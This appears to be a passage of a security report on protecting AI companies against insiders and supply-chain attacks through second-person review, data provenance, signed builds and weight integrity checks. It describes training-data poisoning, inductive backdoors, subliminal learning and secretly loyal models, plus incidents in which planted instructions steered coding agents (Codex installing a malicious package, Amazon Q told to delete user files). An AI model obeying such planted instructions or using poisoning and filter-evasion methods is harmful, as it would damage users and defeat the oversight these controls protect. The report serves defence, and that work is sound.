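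In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers could find a common flaw in which a program accepts data without checking that it is safe. The flaw is easy to fix once someone sees it. The researchers asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that contained it. Many who missed it at first found it after a warning that a vulnerability was present, but 60 participants (41%) still could not find it.

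This 41% miss rate is higher than the 30% assumed in the earlier calculations about repeated attempts. At this rate, two independent reviewers would both miss the flaw 17% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the participants were working on unfamiliar code in an online experiment and had no stake in the product. Colleagues who know a system well might do better. But the flaw was an ordinary mistake, and an attacker can choose a more obscure one and hide it in a change that looks useful.

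In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues ran another online experiment, with 150 participants, and found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change. Such an instruction is easy to add, but its effect may fade if it appears on every change for a year.

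There is much less evidence on deliberate deception. Researchers sent a handful of intentionally flawed changes to the mailing list where developers review the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Reviewers caught most of them, but there were too few to estimate a detection rate. The developers had not agreed to take part, and this lack of consent is one reason such tests are rare.

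None of these studies measured the review of prompts. A reviewer needs no programming skill to understand an instruction like the one that caused Grok's February incident, so bad edits should be easier to detect when the wording is explicit. It is harder to predict how a model will respond to innocent-looking wording, so the reviewer should see sample answers from before and after the edit as well as the diff.

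Review also has some value when the reviewer misses the problem. The author has to attach a real identity to the change and show it to a colleague, who may remember it later. This deters an employee who fears prosecution but does little against an intruder using a stolen account.

### When an AI writes the change

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne cite earlier reports from large technology firms that AI wrote 25% to 30% of new code. They also note that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025.

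Suppose an engineer, Alice, asks a coding agent to change some code. The agent submits the change under its own account and Alice approves it. A platform that checks only whether the author and approver have different accounts will accept the change, although Alice is the only human involved. If she is malicious, or an intruder has taken over her account, she or the intruder can both direct the agent and approve its work.

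Level 4 of the SLSA Source Track requires two-party review by trusted persons, a term SLSA reserves for humans. A change that an AI agent uploads therefore needs two human reviewers. If a developer uploads the agent's code herself, she counts as one of the two, and a colleague must be the other. An AI reviewer cannot take the colleague's place under this definition, though it may add an extra check.

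SLSA's exception for trusted robots could weaken second-person review. It defines a trusted robot as automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". This definition suits programs that perform one fixed task better than it suits AI coding agents. A developer may be unable to change an agent's own code but can still decide what it writes by prompting it. A company that applied the definition literally could exempt the agent from review and so let anyone who can prompt it change the product alone.

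When GitHub launched a coding agent in May 2025, it barred the developer who requested a change from approving it, which prevented the simplest form of self-approval. To apply the principle fully, a platform would have to track everyone who steered the agent. A colleague who joined halfway through and told it to rewrite a function is also an author, so someone else should approve the result.

Even when two people are involved in a change, only one may have read the code. An engineer who writes a function by hand knows roughly what it does, but one who has an AI agent write it may submit it after checking only that the tests pass. The reviewer is then the first person to read it, and if they assume the engineer has already read it carefully, it may get no careful human review. A company could require the person who prompted the agent to review its output as if a stranger had written it, before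 a second person does the same.

Second-person review takes time, and agents increase the number of changes that people have to read. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend 20 minutes on each change if there are six, but only four minutes if there are 30. SLSA describes a similar limit in large organisations. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main branch stays the same for only about a minute, which is too short to review a new change against the current version. SLSA suggests collecting approved changes on a separate branch and merging them in batches. This keeps the main branch stable for longer but doesn't give reviewers more time.

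Companies can reserve careful human review for the files that matter most. A change to the colour of a button can get a quick look, while an owner should closely review a change to a content filter, a permission or the approval rules themselves. The platform should sort changes by the files they touch rather than by the agent's description, since an attacker who can direct the agent can also tell it how to describe its work.

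### Why nobody can review training data by reading it

A reviewer can read a whole prompt edit in a minute. Reading a training set of 100 trillion tokens, or roughly 75 trillion words, would take one person 2.5 million years at 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

Reading a sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal poisoning, because an attack needs so few poisoned documents. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison has to submit 250,000 documents, or 0.00029% of the training set. If every document in the set were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 87 billion documents, and roughly one in 350,000 would be poisoned before filtering. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 3% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. After filtering, the chance would be about 0.003%.

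If the filter catches 99% of the poison rather than 99.9%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens instead of 287 million. A stricter filter will also remove more harmless text, but the calculation assumes that the filter removes none. If it wrongly removed 1% of clean documents, it would discard about 870 million of them along with the poison, and a person checking the discards would read around 3,500 harmless documents for each malicious one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that losing so much good data would also make the model less capable.

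A reviewer might read the harmful training data and still see nothing wrong with it. In an inductive backdoor attack, the model learns both the trigger and the malicious behaviour by generalising from other examples, so neither has to appear in the data. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates text on unrelated subjects, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait. This works only if both models derive from the same base model, so it is a particular concern for a company that trains new models on the output of its existing ones.

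Second-person review is more practical for post-training, the later stage that turns a general model into an assistant, because the datasets are usually far smaller. They are also mostly private, so an attacker generally needs inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less thoroughly because they expect poison to come from the public internet. However, outsiders can also poison this data. If a company trains on users' ratings, a group of users could repeatedly give a thumbs-up to harmful answers, and the ratings would take effect without any employee's approval.

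Automated monitoring can narrow the search for poisoned training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that monitoring a dataset could identify poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of it, although precision fell as the share shrank.

### Approving data without reading it

People can still approve where the data came from and what happened to it. The multi-party authorization that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for datasets could work much like code review. An engineer who wants to add a collection of web pages would submit its source, size and collection dates, along with the filters to apply and a fingerprint of the contents. A second person would check that the source is acceptable and that the filters ran as described, and might read a sample. If an AI generated the text, the engineer should name the model so that the reviewer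 can judge the risk of subliminal learning.

Approving data or code means little if someone can alter it afterwards. For data, Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend immutable storage, such as drives that can record data only once. The company would also periodically recalculate the data's fingerprints, compare them with the approved ones, and keep copies of the data in separate places in case of damage. These measures would not remove any poison already in the data when it was approved.

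Companies have legitimate reasons to change training data, such as removing duplicates or personal details. A transformation log records every filter and modification. If the log is complete and the original data still exists, an investigator can repeat a step and check whether it gives the same result. A document that appears in the final set but not in the originals, with no logged step to account for it, would be strong evidence of tampering. If someone discovers a backdoor months later, the log also helps the company work out which step introduced the poisoned data and which models used it.

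The filters also need testing, since an attacker might replace one or quietly make it less accurate. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filter removes them. Suppose a company plants 1,000 samples to test a filter that should catch 99.9% of them. A working filter would miss one on average, and the chance of it missing five or more would be below 0.4%. Five misses would therefore justify stopping the process and looking for a cause. The company must remove any planted samples that the filter missed before training, or they could poison the model.

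Someone outside the filtering team should choose the poisoned samples planted to test a filter, and keep them secret. An insider who knew them could write a filter that caught those samples and let other poison through. Requiring a second person's approval for filter updates guards against the same insider. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the work so that no team knows every filter, but they acknowledge that this makes the teams less productive and gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole pipeline. Planted samples test only whether a filter still catches kinds of poison its developers already recognise.

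## Software dependencies that arrive already trusted

Second-person review covers the changes a company's own engineers propose, but much of the code in an AI product comes from outside, mostly as packages that other developers publish publicly. When an engineer adds a package, the reviewer sees a line or two giving its name and version number. The diff doesn't show the package's thousands of lines of code or any further packages it depends on. If the project accepts any compatible newer version, later releases can arrive without a change to that line.

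Code editor extensions, which add features to the editor, usually bypass the repository. An engineer installs an extension once, and the editor updates it automatically. Extensions generally run with the engineer's permissions, so a malicious one can do a lot of damage. Kurmi (2026), in *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours*, reports that attackers breached GitHub in May 2026 through a poisoned extension with 2.2 million installations.

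Plugins for AI agents raise the same problem, as do instruction files, the plain-text files that a coding agent reads for guidance. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was written to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious package. Few people would treat a text file in that folder as software that needs approval.

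Approving software by name also assumes that the name will keep the same owner. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the security firm Koi found Cursor, Windsurf and other AI code editors recommending extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, the public registry they use. The editors had inherited the recommendations from Microsoft, whose marketplace did contain the extensions. Anyone could have registered the missing names in Open VSX, and the editors would have recommended that person's extensions. *Flawed extension scanning*, a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a similar case. A stranger had claimed the Open VSX name of an extension the user had in Microsoft's editor, and Cursor installed the stranger's version when transferring the user's extensions.

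AI agents now choose and install packages themselves. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom Security studied dozens of organisations and found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. These figures exclude the packages' own dependencies. At ten minutes each, reviewing 350 packages would take about 58 hours a month for one developer's machine.

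### From a publishing account to a developer's machine

A project's maintainers, the people who control it, merge a change into its source code. An automated build turns the source into a finished file, and a publishing account uploads the file to a registry, such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns. A marketplace may then copy the file from the registry and serve it to users, whose editors or package managers download and run it.

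| Step | What an attacker could capture | Where a second approval could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A maintainer's account, or the role itself | Another maintainer reviews each change |
| Build and upload | A publishing token, or the automation that holds it | Another maintainer checks the finished file |
| Registry | The rule that decides who may publish a package | The registry holds each release until a maintainer confirms it |
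| Marketplace or mirror | Write access to the stored copies | Two operators approve any change to a stored file |
| Company's acceptance | Nothing, if updates are automatic | An employee admits each new version |
| Developer's machine | An agent or program that can install software | Someone other than the requester approves the installation |

An approval protects only against attacks that begin at or before its own step. If an attacker replaces a file in the marketplace, it makes no difference how many maintainers reviewed the original. Four cases, each starting at a different step, show this.

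### xz: an attacker becomes the maintainer

The xz backdoor of 2024 began with the source code. xz is a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and a volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

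On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached development versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. No victims are publicly known.

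Nobody else had to approve Jia Tan's releases. Even if a second person had been required to approve them, Jia Tan would have counted as one of the two trusted persons that SLSA's highest source level requires, having earned the role through two years of real work. Jia Tan also hid the script that activated the backdoor, including it only in the release archive, so a second maintainer who reviewed only the public repository would have missed it.

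### Amazon Q: instructions as the payload

Amazon Q is a coding assistant available as an editor extension. In July 2025 an outsider added code to the extension's public repository using an access token with excessive permissions. Amazon had left the token in its build system's configuration. Amazon's release process then included the outsider's code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, when the extension had nearly a million installations.

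The added code was meant to give Amazon's AI agent a written instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent already had tools to find and erase them, so the attacker did not need to write a program to do it. Scanners for known malware have little to detect in such an instruction, though a person reading it would have understood it immediately.

Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. It issued a clean version about a week after the bad release. Two approvals were missing, one on the change to the repository and one on the finished extension before it went out to users.

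### npm: permission to publish tied to a name

Attackers often steal the long-lived tokens that developers use to publish packages. In July 2025 npm introduced Trusted Publishing to make such tokens unnecessary. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. When the repository's automation runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

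Bloom Security found that npm identified a package's GitHub repository by name and ignored the permanent number GitHub assigns to each repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and inherit permission to publish the package. The flaw applied only if the repository had not yet published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the exposed packages had more than a million combined downloads a month. That averages only several hundred per package, but an attacker might need only one package that a widely used program includes.

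Bloom tested the attack on its own packages and reported it on 6 June 2026. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days later. A new permission now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes successfully. The first successful publication ties the permission to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom researcher Golan Myers told Zorz it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

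A hijacked release would also have carried a valid provenance record that accurately named the attacker's repository. To detect the hijack from that record, a user would have had to know which repository to expect. Before the fix, npm treated a decision the maintainer had made once, perhaps months earlier, as approval for every later release, without requiring anyone to confirm the new one.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

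On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice*, issued that day, says the exposure lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users had received the malicious version. The notice listed version 2.1.313 as affected, and Cursor later added 2.1.312.

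Anthropic had not published the tampered copies. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, traced the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, a supplier of AI training and computing services. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding-agent sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The key was read-only, but a few records contained other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

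With those credentials the attacker accessed several online tools that Cursor used and found more credentials there. One of these let the attacker put the malicious files directly on the cache from which the marketplace served copies of extensions to users. The marketplace took its extensions from Open VSX, which never held the malicious files. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, an Anthropic staff member said that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were also fine.

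A single stolen credential at Cursor was enough to replace a file that thousands of people trusted because of Anthropic's name. Cursor did not require a second person to approve the change. Requiring two people at Anthropic to approve each release would have made no difference, because the attacker needed neither Anthropic's publishing account nor a flaw in Claude Code. A program that compared each cached file with the original on Open VSX could also have detected the replacement.

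The malicious code collected details about each computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. Cursor said the remote-access step would have failed on most machines, partly because the code had errors and partly because the step needed administrator rights. As with Amazon Q, users were lucky that the attacker made mistakes. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials and warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything.

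Cursor's editor was unaffected because the company releases it from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never reached. The marketplace lacked this separation. Cursor later rebuilt the marketplace, replaced the credentials used across its internal systems and restricted where some of them can be used. Its list of completed measures does not include a second approval for changes to the marketplace's files.

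### How much review updates get, and how long malicious ones last

Imtiaz and Williams, in *Are Your Dependencies Code Reviewed?* (2022), examined the ten latest updates to each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries, including npm. They found that 52.5% of the updates had been only partly code reviewed. Only 9% of the packages had a second person review every change in all the updates studied. Less popular packages with a single maintainer probably do worse. The study measured review by the people who make the packages, and there is much less evidence on how often companies read an update before installing it.

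Estimates of how long malicious packages survive vary widely. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020) found that the 174 malicious packages it studied stayed available for an average of 209 days. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Woodruff, 2025) found that eight of the ten prominent attacks it examined lasted less than a week.

The two results are compatible. Many packages in the older collection had names similar to that of a popular package and relied on somebody mistyping it, so few people ever looked at them. Woodruff's cases mostly involved popular software, which security companies scan and many people use. Neither sample includes undiscovered attacks, so both may make detection look faster than it is.

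### Two-person publishing and staged release

Under two-person publishing, a supplier's release goes out only after a second maintainer approves it. This would probably have stopped the Amazon Q release if the second maintainer had read the changes since the previous version. It might have stopped the xz backdoor, but only if Collin had compared the release archive with the source code or rebuilt it himself.

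The rule mainly burdens volunteers. A sole maintainer can't meet it, and a maintainer whose only colleague is on holiday can't release an urgent fix. It could also help an attacker like Jia Tan, since a lone volunteer who needs a second approver has another reason to accept a helpful stranger. Registries could ease this problem by offering vetted reviewers to important projects, though someone would have to pay them.

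Staged release is less demanding. The build uploads a finished version to a queue, and users can't install it until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) proposed this for npm after the Shai-Hulud malware had spread from package to package. The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reported that the feature became generally available in May 2026. The maintainer has to pass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a hardware key.

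If a package had accepted only staged releases, someone who exploited the Trusted Publishing flaw could have queued a malicious version but not released it. Amazon would also have had a chance to catch the altered extension if its marketplace had offered something similar. Staging would not have helped against xz, where the attacker was the maintainer who would have approved the release, or against the tampered Claude Code extension, which bypassed the registry.

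GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets automation submit releases but not publish them. A maintainer must approve each release, but GitHub does not say that the maintainer must be someone other than the person who wrote the change. Staging therefore splits release authority between automation and a maintainer, and a project that wants two people involved has to add that rule itself. A stage-only token can still change which existing version users get by default. Using the token is optional, and existing tokens keep their powers for now. From January 2027, GitHub aims to stop tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly.

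The approval step briefly interrupts the maintainer at every release. A maintainer who publishes several times a day may start to approve versions without looking at them. The step then still protects against a stolen token, but not against a malicious change that a colleague has merged.

### Waiting before accepting a new version

A company can also refuse any version less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that someone else will discover a malicious one first. This doesn't require any supplier to cooperate. A seven-day wait would have avoided eight of Woodruff's ten attacks, and a 14-day wait would have avoided nine. The exception was xz, although stable Linux systems escaped it because they too adopt new versions slowly.

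For Amazon Q, a seven-day wait would have been borderline and a 14-day wait long enough. The tampered Claude Code extension lasted only 11 hours, but the attacker replaced copies of specific versions, and a tampered file can keep the version number of an older release. An editor that counted seven days from that release's official date might have accepted the file immediately. The count has to start when the exact file first appears, so the editor must be able to distinguish between files with the same version number.

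Waiting also delays security fixes. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. A team that receives ten important fixes a year and waits seven days for each adds a total of 70 days of exposure across the ten flaws. The usual answer is to let urgent fixes skip the wait, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A second person should therefore approve each exception, after checking that someone other than the supplier has confirmed the flaw.

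If everyone waited to update, fewer people would be running new versions and noticing problems like Freund's slow logins. Automated scanners would still examine each release from the first hour, so detection would suffer most for attacks that show up only in use. The drawbacks of waiting are small enough that large platforms have begun to build it in. GitHub added a waiting period to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, as one of the measures announced in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026).

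### An internal mirror with its own approver

An internal mirror is a company's private store of approved packages and extensions. Developers' machines and agents can install software only from this store, and someone outside the team requesting a package decides whether to admit it. The approver can check who owns the package name, whether the finished package file matches the public source, and what the new version can access.

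A mirror that took the Claude Code extension from Open VSX or Anthropic would have protected a company's staff on 29 October, because the malicious copies existed only in Cursor's cache. It would also have stopped the instruction file aimed at Codex from working, since the agent could not have installed a package the mirror did not hold. It would have given the company more time when the npm flaw appeared, and an approver who noticed that a package had a new source repository might have rejected the package. An approver would probably have accepted xz, because it came from its real maintainer under its usual name.

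The main burden is staff time, though the total is less than 58 hours per developer because colleagues tend to use many of the same packages and the approver needs to examine each version only once. A mirror also delays security fixes, and the delay can be longer than a fixed wait if the approver falls behind. The company also has to block direct downloads, or engineers will bypass a slow mirror.

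Cursor's marketplace was a kind of mirror, holding copies of files from Open VSX. The attack succeeded because one credential could overwrite them. A company that builds its own mirror creates the same target. Two people should have to approve replacing any stored file, and the account that downloads new packages should not be able to admit them to the mirror.

### Isolated installation

Isolation limits what malicious software can reach, although it does not keep the software out. A developer can install and run a package inside a container, a closed-off environment that holds only one project's files and no cloud credentials. If the Amazon Q instruction had worked, an agent confined this way could have deleted the project's files but not the company's cloud resources. The Claude Code extension would have set up remote access only to a container the developer could delete.

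Packages can also run code during installation, before anyone uses them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running these installation scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub advises developers to keep the list of allowed packages in the repository, so a colleague can review any addition. Some legitimate packages need scripts to build parts of themselves, and teams will have to approve those one by one. The change does not restrict code that runs when someone starts the program.

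Isolation would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which was meant for production servers. It is also least practical for coding agents and editor extensions, which are useful because they can read files, run commands and log in to other services. A developer who gives an isolated agent the company's cloud credentials so it can finish a task has removed most of the protection.

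## Checking that what runs is what was approved

The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace had the same name and version number as a genuine release. Any approval can fail this way if someone can replace the approved item before it runs. If two people review an AI company's content filter but one engineer can later replace the file on the servers, that engineer alone controls the filter. To prevent this, a company has to identify each approved item by its contents rather than its name, and check those contents again just before the item runs.

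### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one letter gives a completely different one. The method is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. Matching hashes can therefore show that two files are identical, but a hash doesn't show who approved a file. To record that, the approver uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the file changes, the check fails. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from, how it was made and who approved it. It usually lists the hashes of the file and the inputs used to make it, with a signature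 covering the whole list.

### From reviewed source to running program

Suppose an engineer changes the content filter and a colleague approves the new source code. A build service takes exactly the approved version and turns it into the program the servers run, in a fresh environment that the engineer can't log in to. The service then writes a provenance record with the hashes of the source and the program, and signs it with a key the engineer can't read.

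When someone asks to deploy the program, the deployment system recalculates the program's hash, checks the signature on the record and compares the record with a written policy. The policy might allow the filter service to run only programs that this build service made from the repository's main branch. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the program does not start.

Editing the finished program changes its hash, and a program built on an engineer's laptop has no valid signature. If someone uses the official build service on an unreviewed branch, the signature is genuine, but the record names the wrong branch, so the policy rejects the program. The system must automatically block any program that fails these checks, because if it only logs a warning when a record is missing, an attacker can leave the record out.

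SLSA advises against relying on permissions alone to get the same result, by letting only the build service write to the servers, because such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". For example, people gain access for a temporary reason and keep it. When every program needs a signed record to run, someone who has write access by accident still can't get an altered program to run.

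### SolarWinds: clean source, compromised build

Reviewers read source code but rarely see the build. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence exploited this at SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages computer networks. They planted a program on the company's build server that replaced one source file with a backdoored version whenever the server built Orion, then restored the original. The backdoor was never in the source repository, so a second reviewer would not have found it there.

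SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its own certificate, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers used the backdoor against far fewer, including several US government agencies. Customers could use the signature to confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but not to detect that the program differed from the source code SolarWinds' developers had written.

SLSA's Build Track sets out how much protection a build process offers against this kind of tampering.

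| Build level | Main requirement | Main protection | What an attacker needs to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches mistakes, such as building the wrong version | Almost nothing, since the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
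| 3 | The platform keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build | A flaw in the platform that most attackers could not exploit |

Level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but SLSA doesn't claim that Level 3 would have prevented the attack. The attackers were unusually capable, and anyone who takes over the part of the platform that signs records can produce a valid record of a build that never happened. The levels also apply to one product at a time, so a Level 3 program may contain a dependency that meets no level.

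Rebuilding the program on a separate platform is a further check. If a build is reproducible, repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. A company can therefore have two separate platforms build each release and refuse to ship it unless the hashes match. This is a 2-of-2 gate in which the approvers are machines, and an implant on one build server would make the hashes differ.

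Like other multi-party checks, the gate is weaker when the approvers are too alike. According to SLSA, one flaw can let an attacker compromise both platforms if they run the same software. The gate is also hard to use for a company that keeps its source secret, because it would have to give the source to outside rebuilders or pay to develop several independent platforms of its own. For these reasons, SLSA treats reproducible builds as an option.

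### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has used a chain of this kind for years, and some of SLSA's main ideas came from it. Google (2019) publicly introduced the system as a way to reduce insider risk, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work on security at Google Cloud, still described it as the company's practice. The fullest account is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. Borg starts and manages programs across Google's clusters of servers, and Binary Authorization, or BAB, decides which programs Borg may start.

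The aim is to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by mistake. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most source code, and the reviewers include an owner of the system it changes. An isolated build system then produces the program and a signed record of its provenance.

Each service has its own identity, which it uses to request data from other services. When someone submits a program to run under that identity, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the program meets the service's policy. The controller only issues the certificate that proves the program's identity if the program meets that policy. An unapproved program therefore lacks the credentials to read user data, even if the employee who submitted it had permission to deploy software.

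By default, a policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, that the code comes from a specified place in the repository, and that the settings supplied at deployment have gone through the same review as code. The policy is itself code, so an engineer needs a reviewer's approval to weaken it.

The rule about settings matters a great deal for AI products because a system prompt is a setting. If the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 edited the live service directly, a check like Google's could have helped, provided the service loaded its prompt only from an approved file and rejected any file with the wrong hash. An edit to the live copy would then have caused an outage or had no effect, rather than changing Grok's answers.

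BAB also rechecks running programs at least once a day, in case a policy has changed since they started. If a program fails the recheck, BAB only notifies the service's owners. In an emergency, a developer can skip the check at deployment by giving a written reason. Google then relies on detection instead of prevention, so BAB saves a reference to a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

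Some gaps are permanent. Services without access to sensitive data may use a weaker policy or turn BAB off. Google also doesn't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. Most importantly for AI, Google says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to the iterative development of machine learning code, and that it uses unspecified "alternative controls" there. An AI company that copied both the system and this exception would leave some of its most sensitive code under controls it knows little about.

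Google gives no figures for how many attacks BAB has stopped, so the case for it rests on its design and on Google, a very large company, having managed to keep working with it. Google had the unusual advantage that most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one deployment system. A company with a dozen of each would have to merge them first or write a separate check for every combination.

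### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

A chain can have every record in place and still fail because the last program never checks what runs against what was approved. *Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, describes this mistake in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, four of the most widely used coding agents.

These agents install plugins from marketplaces. A plugin's owner might publish harmless code, wait for it to pass review and then replace it with malicious code, or an attacker might take over the repository and do the same. Marketplaces guard against both by pinning, which means recording the hash of the version they reviewed. Every agent should then install only that version.

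The agents used the hash to request the pinned version but did not check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code, and the agents would still report that they had installed the approved version.

In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A harmless plugin could therefore have turned malicious without the user doing anything. An organisation that carefully reviewed its plugins and pinned every one was still exposed.

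According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw can be fixed with one line of code. The line makes the agent check which version of the plugin it has fetched and stop unless that matches the pinned version. AIR had reported the flaw in June. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

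AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product, and it used its disclosure to advertise that customers of both were safe, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound alarming. But two of the vendors changed their software in response. AIR is also right that a marketplace could not fully solve the problem. The agent on the user's machine makes the final choice of what to run, so the check has to happen there.

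Pinning does not protect against changes in a live service that a plugin depends on. Many plugins connect an agent to an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give models access to tools. Red Hat (2026) points out that whoever runs the server can change what it returns without editing the plugin's code or passing any review. The hash covers the server's address but not its responses. To guard against this, a company can run its own copy of the server or check the actions the agent takes afterwards.

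### Checking the weights of a finished model

A finished model suits this kind of check because its weights should never change. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Once it approves a checkpoint for release, it can hash each of the checkpoint's files and sign the list of hashes. Every server that loads the model recalculates the hashes and refuses to answer requests if any differ from the signed list.

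The check takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. One machine that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes to check it, and 64 such machines that each hashed an equal share would need about 16 seconds.

Without a check that the running model is the approved one, anyone who can write to the right folder may be able to swap the model easily. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay about models that covertly serve one person or group, Banerjee suggests that employees probably select models by an identifier that points to a location in cloud storage. An attacker could replace the model there with a poisoned one without changing the identifier. Banerjee recommends integrity checks on the stored files, a version history and regular audits. In a similar attack on ordinary software, described by SLSA, an intruder used leaked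 credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers of Codecov, a software testing company, downloaded its program.

Servers often run a converted copy of the approved weights. Engineers may round the numbers to save memory (quantisation) or split them among many chips. Either step changes the files, so their hashes no longer match the approved ones. The company has to treat the conversion as another build, in which an isolated service starts from the approved checkpoint and signs a record of what it produced. If an engineer could convert the model on a personal machine and sign the result, that engineer could bypass the earlier checks.

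The signed list should also include the system prompt, the filters and any small sets of extra weights that adjust the model. Otherwise a server could run the approved model with an unapproved prompt. A check at loading misses later changes to the weights in the chips' memory. To catch those, the company would have to read the weights back from time to time and hash them again.

### Why hashes help less during training

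A hash comparison requires an approved hash to compare against, and a model in training doesn't have one. Each training step changes the weights and so produces a completely different hash, whether the change is legitimate or malicious.

Repeating a training run to check it, as with a reproducible build, usually won't produce the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent a difference of 1 between numbers that large. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips may combine their results in a different order each time, and small differences grow over later steps. Repeating a large run would also roughly double its cost.

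Hashes can still protect checkpoints between steps. The training system can sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature before resuming, so that nobody can replace the file unnoticed during an interruption. It can also record which code, settings and data batches it used between checkpoints.

With those records, auditors can replay parts of the run. Suppose the run saves 1,000 checkpoints and the auditors replay ten randomly chosen intervals between them, for about 1% of the original cost. If an attacker tampered with the weights in only one interval, the auditors have a 1% chance of choosing it. If the attacker had to tamper with 100 intervals, the chance of choosing at least one is 65%. The auditors must allow for small rounding differences, and an attacker might keep each change within that allowance. Replay also doesn't detect poisoned training data, because training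 on the same data reproduces its effects.

### Sign-off before a model is promoted

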